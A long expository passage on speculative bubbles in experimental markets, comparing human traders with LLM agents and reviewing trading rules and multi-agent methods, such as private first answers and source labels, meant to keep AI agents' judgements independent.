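Duffy and Ünver asked how little thought it takes to produce a typical bubble. They simulated nine artificial traders who choose at random whether to buy or sell, with the chance of buying starting near one half and falling over time. Each trader then names a price:

order price = (1 − α) × random number + α × last period's average price

The random number lies between zero and κ times the current fundamental value. All traders have the same α and κ. They can't spend cash or sell shares they don't have. They have no strategy and form no beliefs about what others know or will pay.

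An example with α = 0.7 and κ = 3 shows how this shape arises. Period 1 has no earlier price, so the formula uses zero and the average order is only 162, below the share's value of 360. The average order rises above the value in period 3 and peaks at 369 in period 5, when the share is worth 264. The falling value then lowers the average order, but the weight on past prices slows the decline, and it ends at 117 when the share is worth 24. If shares traded at these average prices, the relative deviation would be 41% and the relative absolute deviation 59%. In the full model, the growing number of sellers can make the fall steeper.

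Duffy and Ünver chose the model's settings to make its simulated markets resemble the human ones, and found that it also tracked results from other versions of the experiment without further adjustment. Some overpricing is built in, because they always set κ above 2, the level at which prices would settle at the fundamental value. The model therefore can't show that people trade at random, and Duffy and Ünver don't suggest that they do. But it does show that a price rise followed by a crash is poor evidence of what traders believed.

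### Mostly sober prices with early language models

In *LLM Trading*, an earlier version of their comparison of human and AI traders, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used a market in which a share's value stays constant. Each period, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability and cash earns 5%. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so a share is always worth 14.

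Each of six AI models traded in three separate markets, with 20 copies of the same model in each market. Every period, the agents submitted sealed orders, forecast future prices and updated notes that they could read in later periods. Nineteen groups of people traded under similar rules. Because the asset's value is constant, the relative deviation can be calculated directly from the average price.

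| Traders | Average price | Relative deviation | What prices did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.65 | 5% | Stayed close to 14 |
| GPT-4o | 14.94 | 7% | Stayed close to 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.43 | −4% | Fell well below 14, then recovered |
| Mistral Large | 15.17 | 8% | Rose a little, then fell below 14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.48 | 18% | Rose steadily without a crash |
| Grok-2 | 18.17 | 30% | Formed a small bubble and crashed |
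| People | 31.31 | 124% | Formed large bubbles in many groups |

Even the model whose prices strayed furthest from the fundamental value stayed far closer to it than people did. Henning and colleagues report a mean squared error of 26.4 for GPT-3.5, but the error works out to about 7 from the model's average price and the spread around it. The conditions weren't quite the same, since people had 20 seconds to enter orders and also chose between gambles after every period.

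The agents forecast higher prices than those at which they traded. GPT-4o agents expected an average price of 17.1 ten periods ahead, although the price averaged 14.9. GPT-3.5 agents expected 25.3, when the price averaged 16.5. So a market can look like a textbook example even when its traders expect a price rise that does not happen.

Henning and colleagues also ran three markets with four agents from each of the six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, and the third formed a noticeable bubble that peaked lower than a typical human one. Three runs are too few to estimate how often bubbles form in such markets.

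### Human patterns in a similar market

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran a 20-period version of this market with 14 models and found much larger errors. Averaged over all models, the price rose above 14 early on and later came back down. The typical error (root mean squared error) was under 0.1 for DeepSeek V3 but more than 10 for GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model the same size as Llama 3.1 70B, had an error of only 0.2.

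The agents extrapolated from past price changes, giving the latest two or three more weight than older ones. After a 10% rise in the latest period, their forecasts of the return over the next ten periods were 4 to 6 percentage points higher than they would otherwise have been. Agents with higher forecasts were more likely to buy, so the forecasts fed back into the price. When buy orders outnumbered sell orders in one period, the price tended to rise in the next, as Smith, Suchanek and Williams had also seen among people.

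The evidence for another parallel with people, the disposition effect, is less convincing. This is investors' tendency to sell shares that have risen since they bought them and keep those that have fallen. Ouyang and Sui found that an agent was 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be a net seller when the price was above its average purchase price. But agents received their first shares free, and the researchers counted these as purchases at 14. An agent that had never bought a share would therefore show a gain whenever the price was above 14, which is also when shares were overpriced and a sensible trader would sell.

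### Forecasting without trading

*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025), which preceded their study of bubbles with Saxena, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in two kinds of forecasting market. In one, higher forecasts raise the price, by almost the same formula as above plus a little random noise. In the other, higher forecasts lower the price, as when farmers expect a high price, plant more and end up with a glut. The price in this second market is (123 − average forecast) / 1.05, again with noise. Both markets are stable at a price of 60.

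The researchers already knew how people behave in these markets, so they could compare how strongly people and the models followed trends. In the market where forecasts raise the price, people on average added about 0.67 of the latest price change to their forecasts. After a rise of 6, for example, they would add about 4. GPT-4 followed trends about as strongly as people did, and GPT-3.5 followed them more strongly. In the farmers' market, neither people nor the models followed trends much.

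Similar habits still led to different prices. In the market where forecasts raise the price, GPT-3.5 produced large, slow price swings that never settled. GPT-4's prices soon settled slightly above 60 when it could read its last three answers, but did not settle when it could read only its latest one. Agents running the same model also varied less in their strategies than people did.

### The same market, calm or wild

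Saxena and colleagues then gave 15 models the version in which people had formed the largest bubbles. Six agents forecast the price for 50 periods, and each earned more the closer its forecasts were to the actual price. They knew the average dividend and the interest rate but not the pricing formula. Forecasts could not exceed 1,000, but agents learned of this limit only if they tried to go above it. The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, which is five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods. The table shows some of the models.

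| Forecasters | Runs with a bubble | Relative deviation | Periods from start to peak | Periods from peak to half the peak price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 83% | 240% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 617% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 325% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 212% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 | 100% | 142% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 26% | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 1% | – | – |
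| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Five of the 15 models formed bubbles, three forecast 60 or very close to it, and the other seven made biased forecasts without forming bubbles. Qwen3-14B came closest to the human results overall, although its bubbles grew faster and deflated more slowly than those in the human markets. They grew far too fast to be rational bubbles.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that models of middling ability are most prone to bubbles if they also extrapolate aggressively. They argue that weaker models can't extrapolate a price trend, while stronger ones calculate the fundamental value. A test with Qwen3-14B supports part of this explanation. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on and in none of the 40 with it off. When the researchers left reasoning off but asked the model to consider accelerating trends, bubbles formed in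 52% of 40 runs. More reasoning can therefore make a market less stable if it helps the model fit the trend. The evidence that still greater ability prevents bubbles comes from comparing models that differ in many ways.

Models that were calm by themselves did not always stay calm when mixed with others. Saxena and colleagues built a market with one agent from each of six models, only two of which formed bubbles by themselves. They ran it 50 times, changing only the random seed, and bubbles formed in 26 runs. In six of those 26, most of the turbulence came in the second half, so a calm start did not rule out a later bubble. Another 15 runs had very little movement.

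GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, both in the mixture, must have stopped forecasting 60 in some runs, because the price rose far above the limit of about 660 that it would have had if they had continued. To see what they did instead, Saxena and colleagues put each model in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. Both first forecast 60 and then began to follow the trend.

This change was sensible because an error of 7 or more earns nothing, so a forecast of 60 earns nothing when the price is 200, however accurate it is about the dividends. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict the others' forecasts and earned 536 of a possible 1,300 points per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. The market with Gemini also had sharper bubbles than a market of Qwen agents alone, so an agent that knows the right value can still make a bubble worse by acting in its own interest. GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously,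 and its market had slower bubbles.

### Why the results disagree

In the markets of Henning and colleagues, GPT-4o was close to the fundamental value of 14, with a typical error of 0.9. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, which had the same dividends, interest rate and buyback price, its typical error was 5.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's typical error was 0.7 in the first study and 4.3 in the second. The choice of model therefore can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ.

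The way the researchers presented the value can't explain the difference either. Ouyang and Sui told their agents that the stock was worth exactly 14 at all times, while Henning and colleagues gave the dividends, interest rate and buyback price and left the agents to work out the value. Ouyang and Sui's market had the larger errors, even though its statement was clearer. GPT-4o can do the calculation, since a trader in Lopez-Lira's simulation divided the dividend by the interest rate and got the right answer without any official estimate. Stating the value may still help, but testing that would require running the same market with and without the statement.

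The two markets also differed in length, prompt wording and how much price history the agents saw. Ouyang and Sui showed their agents only the last three periods, which could encourage extrapolation. Each model was tested in only a few markets, so some of the gap may also be due to chance.

Design probably matters more when comparing these trading markets with the forecasting ones. A trader who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it, and the promise to buy it back for 14 on a known date gives everyone a reason to worry about holding it too long. A forecaster holds no shares and earns nothing for being right about the value when others are wrong. With human participants, the relative deviation was 124% in the trading market and 240% in the forecasting one, so the forecasting design may be more prone to bubbles whether people or AI agents take part.

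The studies seem to disagree more than they do, because they define bubbles differently. Ouyang and Sui count any period with a price above 14 as a bubble episode, while Saxena and colleagues' standard requires a price above 70. None of the AI markets that Henning and colleagues ran came close to 70, and neither did most of their human markets.

Within a family, newer models often did better, as with the two versions of Llama. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a typical error of 0.5, compared with 7.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But with the standard prompt, Qwen3-14B formed bubbles only when it used a newer ability, step-by-step reasoning, so progress doesn't always make prices more stable. Results for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash suggest that the more capable models can identify the asset's value but will abandon it when others do. For such models, markets of identical copies may be a poor guide to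 behavior in mixed markets. Ouyang and Sui's mixed markets also suggest this. Pairing a bubble-prone model with a steadier one often reduced the mispricing, but in some pairs the error was about as large as for the worse model alone.

Instructions can affect an AI trader's behavior as much as the model does. Lopez-Lira built a market in which every AI trader ran on GPT-4o but had a different role, such as value investor, trend follower or market maker. The traders kept to their roles even when this lost them money, so a firm that deploys a trend follower should not expect it to stop following trends when the price becomes unreasonable.

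In one of Lopez-Lira's experiments, the share was worth 28 and the price started at either 14 or 56. When it started at 14, it rose towards 28 within 15 rounds, but when it started at 56, it stayed far above 28. Lopez-Lira suggests that the agents corrected low prices better than high ones. A simpler explanation may be that two of the eight traders had instructions to be optimistic about the price, and none had instructions to be pessimistic.

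### What the agents' explanations add

Researchers usually have to guess why a human trader bought. LLM agents write down their reasons before each order or forecast, so researchers can distinguish a trader who has forgotten the fundamental value from one who hopes to profit from others' mistakes. In Saxena and colleagues' experiment, agents in runs with bubbles seldom mentioned a fundamental value and often described accelerating trends. Gemini 3 Flash's explanations also showed that it was modeling the other forecasters, which its forecasts alone would not have proved.

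Ouyang and Sui had another model, DeepSeek, score their agents' notes for 20 possible motives on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for knowingly buying an overpriced share to resell it was about 0.2 higher when the price was above the fundamental value of 14, and the score for chasing momentum rose by almost as much. They conclude that many agents joined the bubble deliberately. But part of this difference is automatic, because an agent can hardly write about riding a bubble when the price is at or below the fundamental value.

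The notes did help to predict behavior. An agent whose plan leaned towards buying was about 20 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer in the next period than one with a neutral plan. The connection is loose, though, and it doesn't prove that the stated reason caused the order.

An agent's stated reason sometimes conflicts with its action. In one of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' markets, a bubble stopped growing when a GPT-3.5 agent lowered its price forecast by 2.5, even though it explained that the upward trend would continue. The researchers attribute the lower number to random variation in the model's output. Anyone who read only the explanations would have missed the event that ended the bubble. GPT-4.1 showed a milder mismatch in Saxena and colleagues' experiment, where it described accelerating trends but moderated its forecasts and never formed a bubble.

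An agent may also be repeating what it has read about bubbles. When Saxena and colleagues showed models the instructions, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash could all name the original experiment. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the pricing formula during the experiment, although nobody had given it the formula. Recognizing the experiment didn't always lead to the same result, since o3 always formed bubbles and Gemini 3 Flash never did when it played against copies of itself. But recognition does make an agent's fluent account of speculation weaker evidence that it worked out the strategy from the market it was trading in.

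Of Ouyang and Sui's scores, the one most relevant to mirages is for reasoning about asymmetric information, where some traders know more than others. It rose by less than 0.01 when the price was above 14, one of the smallest differences they found. There was little reason for the score to rise, because all the agents knew the value of the share and nobody could have had inside information. As far as their notes can be trusted, these agents paid too much because they expected the price to keep rising, and they hardly considered whether somebody else knew more.

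## Trading rules and disclosures that reduce baseless prices

The agents in Ouyang and Sui's bubbles hardly thought about insiders, so telling them there were none would probably have changed little. A trading rule helps only if it interrupts a step that traders are taking. In a mirage, one trader mistakes a chance trade for a sign of inside information, others react to that trader's response, and people with money push the price further than doubters can push it back. Different rules target each of these steps, and most also hinder traders who have real information.

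### Announcing how many insiders there are

In the earlier example of an asset that pays 10 or 20, three purchases in a row raised an onlooker's valuation from 15 to 18.3 because the onlooker couldn't tell whether insiders were present. An onlooker who was told there were no insiders should keep the valuation at 15, since the purchases would carry no information about the payoff. If insiders were announced, the valuation should rise to 19.8. In theory, then, disclosure prevents mirages and also helps real information spread.

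Schnitzlein (2002), in *Price Formation and Market Quality When the Number and Presence of Insiders Is Unknown*, tested the effect of disclosing the number of insiders in markets where dealers quoted prices. When everyone knew the number before trading began, the results broadly matched standard theory. When it was secret, insiders varied the timing and size of their trades to hide from the dealers and one another, and the dealers struggled to identify them. According to Morone and Nuzzo, the insiders also competed less aggressively, and prices took longer to reach the asset's value.

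Stöckl (2013), in *Price efficiency and trading behavior in limit order markets with competing insiders*, found much less benefit in markets without dealers. Six uninformed traders and zero, one, two or four insiders traded for four minutes in a double auction. The asset was equally likely to have any value between 20 and 80. In some markets nobody learned how many insiders there were, in some only the insiders did, and in the rest everyone did.

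Across 192 markets, having four insiders instead of none reduced the gap between the average price and the true value by about 16. Telling everyone how many insiders there were reduced the gap by only 1.8, which was not statistically significant, although the data don't rule out a reduction of about 4.

Stöckl suggests that people can detect insiders from the trading itself. Large price changes were more likely to follow other large changes in markets with four insiders than in markets with none, and this pattern may have revealed the insiders. Some of the traders in Schnitzlein's markets were simple programs that couldn't detect such patterns, so an announcement could add more information.

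The null result is weaker evidence about mirages than about insider trading in general. Only 30 of the 192 markets had no insiders, and the study measured the gap between prices and a value that nobody in those markets knew. If everyone had sensibly traded at 50, the average gap would still have been about 15. It was 24 when nobody knew that insiders were absent, which suggests that prices were well away from 50. The gap was smaller when traders knew this, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). Measuring how far prices were from 50 would have been a better test.

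Disclosing how many traders are informed is difficult mainly because somebody has to know the number. People who trade illegally on inside information won't register as insiders. Traders who pay for honest research might also object, because they profit less if others can easily recognize informed orders, and they may then do less research. Disclosure is more practical when an organizer hands out the information, as a company might in an internal prediction market.

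### Making traders wait

Clearing orders in batches stops traders from reacting to one order at a time, though they can still suspect that insiders are present. Morone and Nuzzo's call markets had fewer mirages than their double auctions, but when insiders knew the true value, prices in the call markets reached it less often.

The table shows how waiting can help onlookers value the asset that pays 10 or 20. Suppose that they see nothing until a certain number of orders have arrived, and then value the asset correctly from the purchases and sales. As before, there is an even chance that insiders are present, and if they are, 80% of orders go in the right direction. Onlookers count as misled if there are no insiders but their valuation is above 17.5 or below 12.5. They count as informed if there are insiders and their valuation is above 17.5 when the asset pays 20, or below 12.5 when it pays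 10.

| Orders before anyone can react | Misled when there are no insiders | Informed when there are insiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 64% |
| 8 | 29% | 80% |
| 14 | 18% | 87% |
| 20 | 12% | 91% |

Waiting improves both figures because no order in a batch can be a reaction to another order in it. But a rule that makes traders wait will prolong the early stage of trading, when prices are less accurate. In Stöckl's markets with four insiders, the average gap between price and value was 8.6 in the first 30 seconds and 1.9 in the last 30, so early traders got worse prices. The example also assumes that onlookers read a batch correctly, which real traders may not do.

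A trading halt interrupts the same chain of reactions but also stops the orders that could correct a mistake. Morone and Nuzzo recommend temporarily switching to a call market instead when a market is under stress. They also recommend a call before each day's trading, and note that the Tokyo and London exchanges already use one. Evidence keeps accumulating after a switch, but someone still has to decide when to make it. A sudden fall in price is a natural trigger, but genuine bad news can also cause one.

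Batching orders does little to prevent bubbles. In a 1993 experiment that Morone and Nuzzo review, Van Boening and colleagues regularly saw bubbles and crashes in call markets of 15 rounds. Traders who expect the price to keep rising can carry that expectation from one batch to the next.

### Less cash, more short selling

In the experiments that Choo reviews, more cash relative to the value of the assets leads to larger bubbles. Restricting cash limits how much people can bet on their beliefs, whether true or false, but doesn't correct the false ones.

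In Morone and Nuzzo's markets, each of nine traders started with 200 in cash and ten units of the asset. Suppose that five insiders know it will pay 20, while the four outsiders learn nothing from the price and will sell for anything above 15. Buying the outsiders' 40 units at 20 would cost 800. The insiders have 1,000 between them, so they can bid the price up to 20. With half as much cash, they could afford only 33 of the 40 units even at 15. The outsiders would still have units to sell, and the price would stay near 15 although most traders knew it was too low.

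A short seller borrows a share, sells it and has to buy one back later, making a profit if the price falls. Short selling lets people who think a price is too high keep betting against it after they have sold all their own shares. Haruvy and Noussair (2006), in *The Effect of Short Selling on Bubbles and Crashes*, found that looser limits on short selling lowered prices but did not make them follow the asset's value.

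Lower prices are an improvement only when the asset is overpriced. Chmura, Bai and Bauder (2019), in *The impact of an insider and short-selling on bubble formation*, found that short selling alone led to large undervaluation, and that adding one insider reduced it. A later experiment, *The effect of short selling and borrowing on market prices*, found that neither short selling nor borrowing had a significant effect on prices, because markets under the same rules varied so much.

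Short selling could even make some mirages worse, because it lets traders who wrongly conclude that insiders have bad news sell more. Most of the mirages in Morone and Nuzzo's double auctions involved this mistake.

A futures market, in which traders agree now on a price for a later date, is meant to influence expectations. Someone who plans to resell a share for 300 in period 10 can find out whether anybody will commit to paying that. But a futures market should offer less protection against a mirage, because traders who mistake chance purchases for signs of inside information will misprice the later date too.

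### Experience and plain statements of value

Trader experience has long seemed the most reliable way to reduce bubbles. Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore (2005), in *Bubbles and Experience*, tested how many traders need it. Groups of six people traded in three successive markets, and novices then replaced two or four of them for a fourth market. Bubbles in that market were much smaller even when only two of the six traders had experience.

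A few good reasoners can also be enough to correct prices in a simpler setting. In a 2004 experiment by Kluger and Wyatt, which Choo describes, groups of six traded the right to switch doors in the Monty Hall puzzle, a right that many people undervalue. If at least two of the six understood the puzzle, competition between them brought the price to the correct level, but only about a quarter of the groups reached that price. Traders who understood the puzzle could profit directly by correcting the price, whereas in a bubble it may be more profitable to join in and sell later.

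The benefit of experience also depends on traders staying in the market. *Bubbles and Experience* studied repeated markets in which newcomers kept replacing a third or two thirds of the traders. By the third market, bubbles had not shrunk significantly.

Kopányi-Peuker and Weber (2018), in *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*, found that bubbles can persist even when nobody leaves. In their experiment, 294 people in groups of six went through the same market three times. A share paid 0 or 10 per period with equal chances, and cash earned 4%, so the share was always worth 125. Some groups traded in a call market, while others only forecast prices and a computer did the trading. Some knew from the start that the experimenters would buy back every share for 125, and others didn't learn this until the end. (A third set of groups, not in the table, learned it after the first round.)

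| Market | Told the value | Average price, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call market | At the start | 583 | 540 | 500 |
| Call market | At the end | 705 | 717 | 684 |
| Forecasting | At the start | 475 | 481 | 474 |
| Forecasting | At the end | 376 | 459 | 441 |

Kopányi-Peuker and Weber counted a bubble when the average price was at least twice the value. All nine call markets whose traders knew the value from the start had bubbles in the first round, eight had them in the second and six in the third. Prices in these markets improved, but at that rate they would have needed about nine more rounds to reach 125. In both kinds of market, bubbles began earlier in later rounds, so people may have learned to expect them.

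The two researchers suggest that market length explains the conflict with earlier work. Their rounds lasted 26 to 32 periods, and participants didn't know when a round would end, while earlier experiments usually had 10 to 20 periods and a fixed end. A known last period gives traders a reason to sell before it.

The amount of cash is another plausible cause. Each participant in the call markets began with 5,500 in cash and three shares worth 375 in total, so the cash was worth nearly 15 times as much as the shares. In Smith, Suchanek and Williams's market, the two starting portfolios described earlier held cash worth about 80% of the shares. Repeating the longer market with less cash would show which difference matters.

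The table also shows that simply telling groups the value can do little to lower prices. Call-market groups that knew the value from the start had lower prices than those that didn't, but still paid four times too much. Forecasting groups that knew it had slightly higher average prices. These are averages of eight or nine groups, so chance may explain some of the differences.

Messages about the price itself are not clearly better. Choo reports that public messages such as "the price is too high" had mixed effects in a 2010 experiment by Corgnet and colleagues. A trader who already knows the price is too high but hopes to resell at a profit learns nothing new from such a message. The sender also has to know the right price, and a wrong message would mislead the whole market at once.

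### What carries over to AI traders

Galanis's markets are a partial test of disclosure, because every agent knew which facts the others had learned. Confident errors were still common in January 2026, so this kind of disclosure is not enough to make agents combine information well. These results don't show whether it would prevent mirages among them.

By analogy with the human experiments, an announcement might help agents more than it helped Stöckl's students. Much like the simple programs in Schnitzlein's markets, an agent that trades in fixed turns lacks the cues those students may have used.

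Researchers have tested batch clearing only indirectly. Henning and colleagues' agents traded in batches, mostly at sensible prices, but people formed large bubbles under similar rules, so batching probably isn't the reason. To isolate its effect, researchers would need to run the same agents under both batch and continuous trading, with and without insiders. If they left out the markets with insiders, any delay would look like an improvement.

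The argument for trading halts applies less well to AI agents. People can use a pause to check the news or calm down, but an agent that receives the same prompt after the pause has little reason to decide differently. A halt would be more useful if it triggered a new search for information or a review by a person. By default, Robinhood requires customers to approve each trade, which adds a human review but also delays trades based on real news.

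Cash limits would restrict both mistaken and informed trades by agents, as they do for people. With £50 instead of £1,000, an agent in Galanis's markets could have moved a price of 0.50 only as far as 0.30 or 0.70. This would have limited the damage from the agent that mistakenly pushed the price above 0.99. But it would also have prevented trader 3 in the Medium case, who knows that the answer is no, from lowering a price of 0.50 below 0.30.

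Those agents could also bet against a high price at any time by buying *no* shares, which has much the same effect as short selling. Many markets still ended with prices that strongly favored the wrong outcome, so the ability to bet against a price doesn't help much if no trader recognizes that it is wrong.

Experience is the safeguard most likely to be lost when LLM agents replace human traders. A market of agents without memory resembles human markets with a steady inflow of newcomers, except that every trader is new. Developers could give agents a record of earlier markets. If agents respond as Dufwenberg and colleagues' traders did, giving the record to a third of them might be enough to reduce bubbles, and a record is easy to copy. However, the same record could teach agents to buy into a bubble earlier, as Kopányi-Peuker and Weber's participants seem to have learned to do. Galanis's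 markets used general feedback, which is not a test of giving agents such a record.

Ouyang and Sui's experiment is a more direct test of statements of value, because they told their agents what the share was worth. Some of the agents still paid far more, as did some of Kopányi-Peuker and Weber's participants, who also knew the value.

Only AI markets would need a limit on how many traders may use the same model. Saxena and colleagues' results suggest that this limit would not be enough to keep prices stable, since bubbles formed in about half of the runs of their mixed markets, where no two agents shared a model. The limit might still reduce the number of agents that make the same mistake at the same moment, but a regulator would have to measure how similarly the models behave, because models with different names may still trade alike.

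## Ways to keep the judgements of AI agents independent

Limiting how many traders run the same model is one way to keep their judgements independent. Other measures change what agents see before they answer or what they report afterwards, and most of these can work in discussions and votes as well as in markets. But an agent that stops adopting other agents' mistakes may also stop learning from those agents.

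### Resisting wrong answers and accepting right ones

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, measured both effects in 23 open-weight models. Each model first answered a question alone, then saw it again with a note that its peers had all given a different answer. When the model had been right, the researchers showed it a wrong peer answer and recorded how often it kept its own (resistance). When it had been wrong, they showed it a correct one and recorded how often it switched (receptivity).

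Models that had first answered correctly switched to their peers' wrong answer on 22.8% of the general multiple-choice questions, 54.8% of the hard science questions and 71.0% of the factual questions without answer options.

The researchers tried five prompts meant to make models firmer while still requiring an immediate answer. Every significant gain in resistance came with a loss of receptivity. On the general questions, Reflection, the strongest earlier method, raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. To avoid this loss, the researchers wrote another prompt that told the model to change its answer only for a reason it could name. That prompt raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7. On a graph of resistance against receptivity, the prompts fall close to a single downward line, which is the "frontier" in the paper's title.

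These figures give a rough test of when such a prompt is worth using. Reflection helps overall only if the agent is right when its peers are all wrong at least 1.9 times as often as it is wrong when they are all right. That might be true of a strong agent among weak ones, but a weak agent among strong ones would do better to keep listening to its peers.

Step-by-step reasoning was a partial exception. In 20 subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It made little difference in 37 subjects that depend on recall, and on the other two sets of questions it raised one measure while lowering the other, as the prompts did. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the gains to the derivation, which gives the model evidence that did not come from its peers. They divided the subjects after seeing the overall pattern, but a rater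 who knew nothing about the study classified 56 of the 57 the same way.

Having one correct dissenter among the wrong peers cut the 22.8% to 15.3%, but a "devil's advocate" who offered a second wrong answer hardly helped. Ordering one agent to disagree is therefore a poor substitute for including an agent with relevant knowledge.

### Private answers before contact

If agents answer before they see what the others have done, they can't copy one another's mistakes. The group can then vote on those original answers even if a later discussion goes badly.

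Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how much accuracy a group loses by voting on its private first answers instead of debating. They tested three small models, having three copies of each either debate or reconsider alone for three rounds. Debate raised accuracy over the vote by 1.2 points for two of the models and by 0.5 points for the third, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. But all three copies settled on the same wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often after debate than after reconsidering alone.

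Groups that began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, so their unanimity added little to the private vote. On questions where the copies had first disagreed, three debaters were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, by the effective-number formula, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three copies that reconsidered alone.

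Telling an agent to think for itself after it has read its peers' messages is often too late. Batra and colleagues made agents answer just after they had read those messages, before they wrote any reasoning. Among agents that would go on to change their answer, 49% to 65% already gave the new one, compared with 13% to 35% when there were no peers.

*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) tells agents to rederive the key steps "BEFORE reading peers", but the same prompt already contains the peers' responses. Making two separate calls to the model, with the peers' answers only in the second, would enforce the order. Hussain and Nielbo's reasoning prompt also displayed the peers' answers, so separate calls might improve on their results.

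In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), groups of Llama 3 agents did better when each agent wrote its own first solution. Accuracy also tended to fall as the discussion before the first vote grew longer, although those results were noisy.

Private answers lose their value if agents give them only after contact. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 agents with assigned roles and opinions discuss contested political questions for ten rounds. A separate model scored each message from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for), and the researchers tracked the variance of the scores. In the standard setup, the variance halved by round 2.8 on average. When each agent wrote a private reply as well as a public one, the variance of the public replies halved about a round later, but the variance of the private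 replies halved as early as in the standard setup, so the agents' private views had converged too.

In a market, the organizer could ask each agent for a valuation before trading opens. The later price could then be compared with those valuations, and agents could still learn from the price.

### Hiding votes and limiting contact

An organizer can also let agents talk but hide the running vote, so that no agent joins a majority just because it is ahead. Kaesberg tested several changes to what voters could see, including public or anonymous voting, access to the whole discussion and the agents' confidence, but none made much difference. However, the agents had already discussed the question for three rounds, so hiding the votes may have come too late to matter.

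Fadel and colleagues tried a broader version in which they removed names, merged messages that said nearly the same thing and added a note saying that the number of arguments for a view is not a reason to accept it. They also brought back views that had almost disappeared and asked each agent twice, with the two sides in opposite orders. The final variance was higher than usual in 84 of 108 runs, but it took only about one more round than usual to halve. Because the researchers tested these changes together, it is unclear which of them helped.

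Another option is to let each agent see only a few others. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, connected seven agents to between two and six neighbors each and had them judge 448 claims from a fact-checking website. After every round, a formula combined each agent's vote with its neighbors' votes:

score = [α × p × y + (1 − α) × Σⱼ pⱼyⱼ] / [α × p + (1 − α) × Σⱼ pⱼ]

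Here *y* is 1 if the agent judges the claim false and 0 if it judges it true, *p* is its stated confidence, and *j* runs over its neighbors. The agent's new vote is "false" if the score is at least 0.5. With α = 0.75, which usually gave the best accuracy, an agent's own vote counts three times as much as each neighbor's. If all are equally confident, an agent with six neighbors changes its vote only if at least five disagree with it, and two disagreeing neighbors are never enough.

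At that setting, groups of GPT-4o agents were right 79% of the time and took 5.1 rounds to agree when each agent had two neighbors, compared with 85% and 3.4 rounds when each had six. This suggests that limiting contact lowers accuracy, but the 6-point gap could be noise, since Han and colleagues state only that their standard errors were below 9 points. However, groups with many connections and a low α made more high-confidence mistakes.

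An agent with α set to 1 can still be influenced by its neighbors, because it reads their reports before it votes. Han and colleagues call this setting "fully independent", but it only makes the formula ignore the neighbors' votes.

### Five votes and one check

Labeling each vote with its source adds information, so it avoids the loss that comes with hiding votes. For example, five agents might have to decide whether a supplier's safety certificate is genuine, starting from a 50% chance that it is. Agent A finds the certificate in a register that is right 80% of the time and votes yes. B, C, D and E vote yes because A did, without checking anything themselves.

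An onlooker who sees only five yes votes may take them for five independent checks. Each check would multiply the odds by 4, taking them from even to 1,024 to 1. If each vote comes with its source, the onlooker sees that one vote was based on a lookup and the other four on the message "A voted yes", so the odds are 4 to 1.

Now suppose that E checks a second, equally reliable register, doesn't find the certificate and changes its vote to no.

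| Situation | Conclusion from votes alone | Conclusion from votes with sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five vote yes | 99.9% likely to be genuine | 80% |
| E checks independently and votes no | 98% | 50% |

The group that sees sources knows that it has two conflicting checks and needs a third. The other group sees a four-to-one majority and has little reason to look further. Source labels can't correct A's mistake if the register is wrong, but they stop it from looking like several separate findings.

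Ignoring everyone except A would also be a mistake if the others had evidence of their own. Suppose B, C, D and E had each noticed a different detail suggesting that the certificate was genuine, and such details are right 60% of the time. Combined with A's lookup, these details would give odds of about 20 to 1 that the certificate is genuine, or a probability of about 95%. A label should therefore describe what evidence an agent adds as well as whom it followed.

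### Whether source labels work

AI agents don't always use such labels. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave models false reports about invented people and asked whether the reports were true. When a note explained that all the copies were reprints of one story, Gemini Flash accepted the claim 79% of the time after three copies but only 20% after ten. Two smaller models, phi4 and Llama 3.2, did not change significantly. Gemini Pro accepted three differently worded reports more often than three identical ones, which is a practical concern because agents often reword one another's messages.

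Labels may work better if they include a track record. Batra and colleagues described a peer to three models as either a professor or an ordinary person, with a strong or a poor record on similar questions. The record influenced all three models more than the status did.

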